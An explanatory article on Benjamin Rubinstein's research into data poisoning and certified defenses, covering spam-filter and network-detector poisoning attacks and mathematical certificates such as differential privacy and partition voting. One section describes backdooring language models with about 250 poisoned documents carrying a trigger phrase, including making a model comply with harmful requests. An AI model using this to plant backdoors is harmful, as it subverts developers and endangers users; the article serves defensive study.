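# Benjamin Rubinstein on certified defenses against data poisoning

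## Poisoned training data and the ANTIDOTE detector of 2009

Benjamin Rubinstein is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne who studies the security of machine learning. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2010. His work on corrupted training data ranges from ANTIDOTE, a 2009 detector of network attacks, to mathematical guarantees that he and his co-authors have published since 2023.

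Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker never has to alter the model directly. Most defenses against poisoning are judged by how well they have performed against specific attacks. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed.

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, is a simple example. It scores each word by how often it appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and it retrains as new mail arrives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an overview that Rubinstein co-wrote, describes a "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes in which the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient marks them as spam, and after retraining, the filter treats each of those words as evidence of spam. Legitimate mail then starts going to the junk folder, and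 the user may well switch the filter off. Rubinstein's thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports that when attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter wrongly flagged 40% of legitimate mail. For a filter that starts with 10,000 messages, 1% means 101 attack emails, according to *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, the 2010 thesis of Nelson, one of Rubinstein's closest collaborators.

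### Counting poisoned examples

Earlier studies of large language models assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Even one percent of that data is an enormous amount of text, far more than one percent of an inbox, so under this assumption larger models are harder to poison.

The assumption looks wrong. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger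 phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to plant a backdoor, meaning bad behavior that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

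The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly mild harm, because they could measure it during pretraining. But they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, and the pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. If the pattern holds, the number of poisoned examples a defense can withstand is a better measure of it than the percentage.

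### Tilting a traffic detector

The 2009 work concerned a much simpler model. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a victim with traffic, and the operator of an internet backbone wants to detect the flood as it crosses the network. The operator can easily see the total traffic on each link. The separate flows from each entry point to each exit point are harder to observe, and a flood in one flow can go unnoticed in the totals.

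Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed a detector for this in 2004, using principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each five-minute reading of the network is a list of link loads, which one can treat as a point $y$ in a space with one dimension per link. Loads on different links tend to move together, so a few directions capture most of the variation. On Abilene, the American research backbone that supplied the data, four directions out of 54 were enough. These four span the "normal" subspace. The detector subtracts the average load $\mu$, splits what remains into a part inside the normal subspace and a residual outside it, and compares the residual with a threshold $Q$:

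$$y-\mu = y_{\text{normal}} + y_{\text{residual}}, \qquad \text{alarm if } \lVert y_{\text{residual}}\rVert^2 > Q$$

A flood on one flow usually loads the links in a combination that ordinary traffic rarely produces, so it leaves a large residual.

PCA selects directions only by their variance, so any direction that varies enough becomes part of "normal", whatever the cause. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) designed an attack that exploits this in *ANTIDOTE*. The attacker picks the flow that will later carry the flood. While the detector collects a week of training data, the attacker sends uneven amounts of junk traffic, or "chaff", along that flow. This raises the flow's variance and tilts the normal subspace towards it. When the flood comes a week later, much of it falls inside the normal subspace, so the residual stays small.

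How much chaff to send, and when, depends on what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker flips a coin at each time step and adds either a fixed amount or nothing. A locally informed attacker can read the current load $y_S(t)$ on the entry link and adds

$$c_t = \bigl(\max\{0,\; y_S(t)-\alpha\}\bigr)^{\theta}$$

where $\alpha$ is typically the average load and $\theta$ sets the strength of the attack. This adds nothing in quiet periods and a lot at the peaks, so the peaks get higher and the variance grows. The globally informed attacker knows the load on every link, including future loads, and can inject chaff anywhere. Nobody could really have this knowledge; Rubinstein and colleagues included the case to see how bad things could get. They also found, after some simplifying assumptions, that this attacker's best plan is to put chaff only on the links of the target flow. The freedom to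 inject elsewhere is worth nothing, which is good news for the attacker who controls a single entry point.

Rubinstein and his colleagues ran their experiments on six months of Abilene traffic from 2004, with 2,016 readings a week for each of 144 flows. They trained the detector on one week of traffic with chaff added. In the following week, they simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute slot and counted how many the detector missed. They chose two weeks on which the PCA detector did especially well.

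When trained on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, the locally informed attacker got 28% of floods through and the globally informed attacker 38%. With around 30% chaff, the globally informed attacker got more than 90% through, although somebody would probably notice that much extra traffic. The 28% is the chance of success for a single attempt, and an attacker who fails can try again five minutes later.

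Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already tried letting PCA keep more directions, and they reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that it did not help.

### The boiling frog

The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any readings it flagged. A patient attacker can get past this filter by increasing the chaff gradually. In the first week of the attack, the chaff is so light that most of it passes as normal. The detector then retrains on data that include this chaff, which slightly changes what it classifies as normal. The next week, a little more chaff can pass, so the attacker sends a little more. The attack is called "boiling frog" after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heating water.

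If the attacker raises the average traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the detector misses 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it misses more than 70%. To reach 50% within a single week, the attacker would need about 18% extra traffic. The short companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, presents this as a trade-off between the attack's duration and the volume of added traffic. The weekly clean-up barely hinders the attack. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only around 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after a month its rejections had fallen to the same low level.

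These multi-week figures come from simulated traffic, which the researchers fitted to one real week. The real Abilene traffic drifted so much that the PCA detector worked inconsistently from week to week, even with no attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easy case for PCA, so a failure there is strong evidence against the method. That seems fair, though the 50% and 70% were not measured on a live network.

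### The defense

Ordinary PCA measures spread by the standard deviation, and a few extreme readings can dominate a standard deviation. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead:

$$\mathrm{MAD}(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\operatorname{median}_i\,\bigl|\,r_i-\operatorname{median}_j\, r_j\,\bigr|$$

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1. Changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 44 but leaves the MAD at 1. Chaff makes extreme values more extreme, so measuring spread with the MAD instead of the standard deviation directly targets the way the attack works.

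No efficient formula gives the direction with the largest MAD. ANTIDOTE therefore uses an existing search algorithm, PCA-GRID, which tries a grid of angles, keeps the best direction so far and searches more finely around it. It then removes that direction from the data and looks for the next one. It also centers the data on a multidimensional median instead of the mean, which an attacker can shift.

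The second change is the alarm threshold. The old one assumed that residuals follow a bell curve. They turned out to have much longer tails, and with the robust subspace the old threshold sat far too low, so that it would have raised alarms on a great deal of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, to the squared residuals and sets

$$Q=\hat c+\hat b\,k(1-\beta)$$

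Here $\hat c$ is the median of the squared residuals, $\hat b$ is a spread estimated from their MAD, $\beta$ is the tail probability at which the operator sets the cutoff, and $k$ is a fixed function derived from the Laplace distribution. An attacker can move the threshold far only by moving the median or the MAD far.

Nelson's thesis has a chapter on the same experiments. For any given amount of chaff, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded plain PCA. With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE still balanced missed floods and false alarms almost ideally, whereas plain PCA deteriorated badly and by 20% was close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than PCA on clean data, but it was already ahead with 5% chaff.

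Half is a real improvement, but many attacks still get through. The results for the globally informed attack should worry a defender more. It was the strongest of the three against PCA and the weakest against ANTIDOTE because, according to Nelson, its optimization targeted PCA. A real attacker who knew that the operator ran ANTIDOTE would optimize against ANTIDOTE instead. These single-week tests included no such attacker, so they don't show how well ANTIDOTE would hold up against one.

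Robust statistics does provide one guarantee, the MAD's breakdown point of 50%, which means that an attacker must control half the data to push the estimate arbitrarily far. But the attacker here only needs to tilt the estimate enough to hide one flood.

### Pointwise certificates

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argued that experiments cannot establish security, because security depends on what could happen, not on what happens on average. They studied a simple detector that flags anything too far from the average of past data. They worked out the best possible poisoning attack on it and proved a limit on how far an attacker who controls a restricted share of the traffic can shift that average.

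The certificates in Rubinstein's later work concern single predictions. Write $D$ for the training set and $f_D(x)$ for the prediction that a model trained on $D$ gives for a test input $x$. A pointwise certificate is a proof that

$$f_{D'}(x)=f_D(x)\quad\text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D\setminus D'|+|D'\setminus D|\le r$$

The first term counts the examples that the attacker deleted from $D$, and the second counts the ones the attacker added. The certified radius of $x$ is the largest $r$ for which the certificate holds. If a legitimate email has a certified radius of 101, no set of 101 added messages can push it into the junk folder, whether they come from the dictionary attack or from an attack nobody has thought of yet. To rule out a 250-document attack on a language model, a certificate would need a radius of at least 250, however large the training set is.

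Under this count, modifying an example is two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A radius of 6 therefore covers six insertions but only three modifications. Counting a modification as one change gives different radii, so radii are comparable only between papers that count changes the same way.

A certificate that counts examples also works better against some attackers than others, and it would do little against the attacks that ANTIDOTE addressed. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who inserts a few points of any kind from one who alters many points, each to a limited degree. The spammer is the first kind, and the sender of chaff is the second. A locally informed attacker changes every reading in which traffic is above average, probably hundreds of the 2,016, and each changed reading counts as two.

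To judge a whole model, researchers report its certified accuracy at $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. If a filter classifies nine of ten test emails correctly, and six of those nine have a certified radius of at least 5, its certified accuracy is 90% at $r=0$ and 60% at $r=5$. An attacker who makes at most five changes cannot push the filter's accuracy on those ten emails below 60%.

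That definition needs the word "correctly" because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A filter that labels every email legitimate, regardless of its training data, has an unlimited certified radius on every input but lets all spam through. If the data were already poisoned when the defender received them but are within $r$ changes of the clean data, a model trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction, though that prediction may still be wrong.

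Nobody can establish a certificate by retraining on every possible $D'$, because there are about $8\times10^{17}$ ways to delete just five emails from 10,000, and far more ways to add five. The proof has to come from the way the model trains. For example, it can rely on a vote among models that each trained on a different part of the data, or on random noise during training, as in Rubinstein's 2023 paper.

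## Provable defenses against poisoning from 2017 onwards

### Bounding the training process

The most direct way to prove that no attack can succeed is to work out the worst that any attacker could make a model learn. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this for a defender who throws out outliers and fits a linear classifier to what remains. The attacker knows the defense and the clean data, and can add poisoned points amounting to a share $a$ of the clean data. Against any fixed model, the most damaging choice is many copies of the single point that the model handles worst, out of the set $F$ of points that pass the outlier filter. This gives an approximate limit:

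$$\text{worst test loss}\;\lesssim\;\min_\theta\Bigl[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+a\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $L_{\text{clean}}$ the average loss on the clean training data, and $\ell$ the loss on one point. An algorithm finds the limit by repeatedly picking the worst point for the current model and updating the model. The points it picks form a usable attack, so one can check how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve. The limit is approximate because deriving it requires assuming that loss on clean training data is close to loss on test data and that the filter discards little useful clean data.

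With a filter that used the true center of each class, no attacker who added 30% poisoned data could push the error above 7% on MNIST-1-7, which involves telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Movie reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Using the true centers is an idealization. When the filter computed the centers from the poisoned data, an attacker who added 30% poisoned data could shift them and raise the error on the digits to 40%.

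This kind of guarantee covers a model's overall loss, so an attacker might still flip the one prediction they care about. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni certified individual predictions instead in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019). Their tool, Antidote, is unrelated to the 2009 detector of the same name.

Their small example has 13 numbers, each labeled black or white. The best split is at 10, with seven white and two black numbers on the lower side, so a tree labels the number 5 as white. If an attacker contributed up to two of the 13, checking every possibility would mean building 92 trees. Antidote instead computes ranges that cover all the possibilities. Removing any two or fewer numbers leaves 10 as a best split and keeps the white share on the lower side between 5/7 and 1, which is always more than half, so the label is safe. For one MNIST-1-7 image, Antidote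 produced a proof against 192 poisoned examples in 90 seconds, which covers about $10^{432}$ training sets. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so the tool fails to certify some safe predictions.

Neural networks are harder to certify because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could produce, and update it at each training step. If all the models in the final region give an input the same label, that prediction is certified. The defender trains one model in the ordinary way. The method can handle attackers who alter examples slightly and attackers who insert arbitrary ones. But the region also includes parameters that no attack could produce, and it can become too large for the method to certify any prediction.

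In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker altered each training example. Solving the problem gives the worst possible attack, so the result is exact. This takes a lot of computation, and they achieved exact certification only for small linear models. Each result holds only for one random starting point and one fixed order of the data.

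### Differential privacy

Differential privacy changes the training itself, so that no single example can matter much. It began as a way to protect the people whose data a model learns from. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

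With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. An attacker who changes $r$ examples can do so one at a time, and the inequality applies at each step. Chaining the steps gives simple group privacy:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{r\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta\,\frac{e^{r\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For the same $\varepsilon$, ten changes allow a factor of 2.7 and fifty changes a factor of 148. The protection is strong against a few poisoned examples but soon becomes meaningless as their number grows.

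Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy as a defense against poisoning. In their setup, the attacker tries to minimize a cost, such as the distance between the trained model and the attacker's target model, and $J(D)$ is the average cost over the training noise when the learner trains on the original data $D$. If the cost is never negative and the learner is differentially private with $\delta=0$, an attacker who changes $k$ examples cannot push the average cost below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, halving it takes at least seven changes. If $\delta$ is positive, the guarantee is weaker, and a finite number of changes may be enough to bring the average cost to zero.

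Ma and colleagues also attacked two private learners and succeeded once they could alter enough examples. Their attacks did less damage than the theoretical bound allows, so either the learners are safer than the bound implies or better attacks exist.

The cost can measure average performance on a test set, in which case the theorem limits how far an attacker can shift that average. It doesn't guarantee that a particular input keeps the same label, a problem Rubinstein and his co-authors took up in 2023.

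The most recent version of this approach, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), certifies single predictions and starts from a fuller description of the privacy guarantee. One pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ describes a training procedure only roughly. A privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. Suppose that, over the random noise, the leading label has probability at least $p_1$ and the runner-up at most $p_2$. If $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the profile for the whole attack, the prediction is safe when

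$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)+\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)>1$$

The first term is a lower bound on the leading label's probability after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability of getting any label other than the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the leading label must still be more probable than the runner-up.

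A defender can numerically combine the profiles of separate random steps, such as adding noise during training (for example, with the sampled Gaussian mechanism behind the 2023 certificate) and adding more noise to the test input. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack, which poisons the data and later adds the trigger to the input.

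### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also go into the data. Randomized smoothing started as a defense against altered test images. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority label. The larger the majority, the more someone can change the image without changing the result.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the theory of randomized smoothing from classifiers to functions in general. One such function takes a training set and an input, trains a model on the set, and returns the model's prediction for the input. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains how this works against an attacker who can change only the training labels. The defender repeatedly flips labels at random, trains a model, and makes a prediction, then takes the majority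 prediction.

Thousands of training runs would be far too slow for a neural network. Rosenfeld and his co-authors therefore kept the features fixed, taken from a model trained elsewhere or learned without the labels, and fitted only a least-squares classifier on top. For a given test input, the prediction then depends only on whether $\alpha^\top y'$, a weighted sum of the labels $y'$, is at least $1/2$, and the defender computes the weights $\alpha$ once. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, then limits the probability of each label without any sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

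On MNIST-1-7, an ordinary neural network did worse than guessing once 4% of the labels were wrong, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. More noise makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the attack grows, but it lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Later work added other kinds of noise, and each combination of noise and attacker needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give one method that covers many of these combinations. They limit how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each example's features move, how far its label changes, and how far the test input changes. The attacker cannot insert or delete examples. The defender draws a random subsample of $k$ training examples, adds noise to their features and labels, trains a model, and adds noise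 to the test input.

An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the noisy data with and without the attack, then solve a small optimization problem to check whether a shift of that size could put the runner-up ahead. There are $n^k$ possible subsamples of a training set of $n$ examples, far too many to examine one by one. However, the bound for a subsample depends only on the number $s$ of altered examples in it, so $k+1$ cases are enough. If the attacker alters $m$ examples, moves each by at most $\varepsilon_f$ and moves the test input by at most $\varepsilon_{te}$, then with Gaussian feature noise of size $\sigma$ the divergence is at most

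$$\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\;\delta_f\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}\right),\qquad s\sim\text{Binomial}(k,\,m/n)$$

where $\delta_f(t)$ is the divergence between two Gaussians whose centers lie $t$ standard deviations apart.

In a backdoor test on MNIST-1-7, certified accuracy was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training data. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set, without subsampling, certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. The benefit of limiting the size of each change shrinks quickly as the limit rises. On all ten digits, doubling the limit from 1 to 2 brought the certificate almost back to what subsampling alone provides. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The method also requires a lot of computation, with 10,000 models trained for the digits.

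A limit on the size of each change describes the 2009 chaff attack better than a limit on only the number of changed examples. But these certificates hold only when at most a few percent of the training set is changed, and the chaff probably altered far more.

### Voting

Subsampling on its own already gives a certificate. Bagging is an old technique in which one trains many models on random subsamples and takes a majority vote. If only a few examples are poisoned, most subsamples contain none of them. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how many altered examples a vote can survive. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, $n$ the number of training examples and $k$ the size of a subsample. Ignoring tiny rounding terms, the prediction survives $r$ modifications if

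$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{n}\Bigr)^{k}<\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

The left side is the chance that a subsample contains at least one altered example. In the worst case, every such subsample moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. With 60,000 examples, subsamples of 100 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the prediction stays the same under up to 305 modifications. Jia and colleagues count a modification as one change.

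They also proved that certifying more requires assumptions about how the individual models learn. On MNIST, their certified accuracy was 91.1% with 100 altered examples. They reported that the privacy guarantee of Ma and colleagues gave a certified accuracy of zero at that attack size, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates the vote shares from a limited number of trained models, 1,000 in this case.

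*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed the element of chance. DPA splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based on that example's content, so adding or removing one example never moves another. Training is also deterministic, so an inserted or deleted example affects only one model and its vote.

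Take 100 parts, with 70 models voting for "spam", 20 for "legitimate" and 10 for some third label. In the worst case, a changed part takes a vote from "spam" and gives it to "legitimate", so the count becomes 69 to 21 and the lead drops from 50 to 48. After 25 such changes the vote stands at 45 to 45. If ties go to "spam", the certified radius is 25. If they go to "legitimate", it is 24. In general, for a predicted label $c$ with $n_c$ votes,

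$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'\text{ wins ties against }c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A modification still counts as two changes, because the example can leave one part and join another.

The proof requires only that the models train deterministically. It pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control the model trained on its part of the data. The radius cannot exceed half the number of parts, but more parts mean less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff. The median radius here is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

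| Images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

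Digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 images, but photos are harder, and splitting CIFAR-10 into more parts made the median radius smaller. If an attacker can only flip labels, every model can safely learn features from all the images, which raises the median radius on CIFAR-10 to 392 flips, with 89% accuracy.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the training set into smaller pieces than Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) does and give each piece to several models. A poisoned example still reaches the same share of the models, but some of those may already be voting against the winning class, so the attacker gains less by corrupting them. The share of test images with a certified correct prediction rose by up to 3.05 percentage points over DPA on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and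 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs. The defender has to train many more models than with DPA.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the models vote but not how they are trained. It adds a second round in which each model votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. Suppose 100 models split 70 to 20, with the other ten choosing a third label. DPA makes no use of those ten, but if they split eight to two in the run-off, the count becomes 78 to 22 and the radius can grow to 27 or 28. The attacker can also try to change which labels reach the second round, so the certificate is the smaller of the limits for the two rounds. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation gained up to 4.79 points on MNIST and 4.73 on CIFAR-10. In some cases, plain DPA with a run-off beat Finite Aggregation while using about one thirty-second of the training computation.

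### Certifying generated text

A language model produces a series of tokens, so there is no single label to protect. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that simply applying DPA token by token fails. The certificate for the tenth token, for example, holds only if the first nine stay the same, and an attacker may change one of those.

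Protecting every token is often the wrong goal. Whether cleaning advice begins with "You" or "To" doesn't affect safety, but whether it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia does. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts how many changes an attacker would need for a chosen token to win the vote. In the 70-to-20 example, 25 or 26 changes could put the runner-up first, depending on how ties are broken. A token with no votes would need 35 or 36. To certify a passage, the defender repeats this count at each position and takes the smallest result.

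They tested the method on models that choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median radius was 249, just under the maximum of 250, so the models must have been close to unanimous on at least half the test cases. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

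The certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples, so its radius of 249 is not comparable to the 250 pretraining documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a document planted in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

Longer answers are harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on human preferences between helpful and harmless replies, with the data split into 20 parts. With one changed example, ordinary DPA guaranteed about the first six tokens of a reply, and a run-off about eight. With nine changes, both guaranteed roughly one token or less. The guarantees for validity covered more tokens, 20 to 25 for one change and eight or nine for nine changes. When the attacker had to spread one budget over a batch of 100 prompts, the figure for nine changes rose to at least 21 tokens. This batch certificate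 limits how many of the prompts an attacker can corrupt at once, but does not protect any particular prompt.

The 20-model vote can certify at most ten changes, but it also helped against a far larger attack. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

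## The 2023 certificate and the error in its group-privacy theorem

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, use differential privacy to certify single predictions against poisoning. Rubinstein is the last of the five authors. The title recalls the 2009 detector ANTIDOTE, which the paper doesn't cite. The two defenses share no method, since ANTIDOTE fits a robust subspace to network traffic and the 2023 defense adds noise to the training of neural networks. The paper builds on work by Ma and colleagues, who showed that differentially private training limits the average damage an attacker can do. Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each test input.

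Their attacker knows the training set, the training procedure and the rule for making predictions, and has unlimited computing power. The only restriction is the number of changes $r$, and a modification counts as two changes.

### Training with noise

The defense relies on the sampled Gaussian mechanism, also known as DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every training example enters the batch independently with probability $q$.
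2. For each example in the batch, the learner computes a gradient, which is the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$.
3. The learner adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and updates the parameters with the result.

If gradients are measured in units of $C$, the limit is 1. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. Liu and colleagues used batches of about 128 images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so $q$ is about 0.002, and a given image is used in roughly one step in 469.

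Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. The usual pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is awkward here. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that even one dose of Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and that combining many steps is difficult. He proposed measuring the difference between the two outcome distributions by their Rényi divergence. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q_0$ and an order $\alpha>1$, this is

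$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int q_0(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q_0(x)}\right)^{\alpha}dx$$

A procedure satisfies $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ for any two training sets that differ in one example. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one training set than under the other. The $\varepsilon$ values of separate steps add up, so a thousand steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ each give a total of 1. If a change in the data can shift a quantity by at most $\Delta$, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $\varepsilon = \alpha\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, as *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) derives.

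### From privacy to a certificate

Liu and colleagues put both kinds of privacy into one form, which they call an outcomes guarantee. For any training sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by at most $r$ changes, and any set $S$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le K\bigl(\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]\bigr)$$

where $K$ is an increasing function. For ordinary and Rényi differential privacy respectively, it is

$$K(x)=e^{\varepsilon}x+\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(x)=\bigl(e^{\varepsilon}x\bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

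Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ must cover all $r$ changes together.

In the Rényi case, the defender can choose $\alpha$, which affects the limit on an attack. Suppose the noise gives $\varepsilon=0.05\,\alpha$, and a label has a probability of 0.05 on the original data. By the formula, an attack can raise this probability to at most 0.235 with $\alpha=2$, 0.103 with $\alpha=8$, and 0.150 with $\alpha=20$. All three limits are valid, so the defender can use the smallest.

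To apply the guarantee to a test input $x$, let $S$ be the set of models that give $x$ a particular label. The defended classifier predicts the label that the random training procedure produces most often. Write $p_1$ for the probability of that label and $p_l$ for the probability of a rival label $l$, both on the data the defender has. After an attack, a rival's probability can be at most $K(p_l)$. The guarantee also works in the other direction, so the leading label's probability must be at least $K^{-1}(p_1)$. Theorem 10 of the paper certifies the prediction if

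$$K^{-1}(p_1)>\max_{l}K(p_l)$$

In words, the leading label's worst case must beat every rival's best case. With ordinary differential privacy and a runner-up probability of $p_2$, the condition becomes

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1-\delta)>e^{\varepsilon}p_2+\delta$$

When $p_1=0.90$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, the prediction is safe as long as $e^{2\varepsilon}<18$, which means $\varepsilon<1.445$. If one changed example gives $\varepsilon=0.02$ and these values add up as in simple group privacy, 72 changes give $\varepsilon=1.44$ and 73 give $\varepsilon=1.46$, so the certified radius is 72.

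The test is somewhat pessimistic because it allows for the attacker's worst possible effect on both labels at once. It makes no assumptions about the network or how the attacker chooses the poisoned examples.

### Estimating the probabilities

The defender doesn't know $p_1$ and $p_2$ exactly and has to estimate them. Algorithm 1 trains many models on the same data, with fresh randomness each time, and counts how many choose each label for a given input. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models for MNIST. They used a method from Jia and colleagues' work on bagging to turn the counts into a lower bound on $p_1$ and an upper bound on $p_2$, and set the allowed chance of error at 0.001.

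If the lower bound for the leading label is below the upper bound for the runner-up, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it looks for the largest $r$ that passes the test in Theorem 10. More changes always weaken the guarantee, so it can use a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. For 60,000 examples this takes about 16 checks. The search takes little compute compared with training the models. Liu and colleagues think the compute needed for training would limit the defense to especially sensitive systems.

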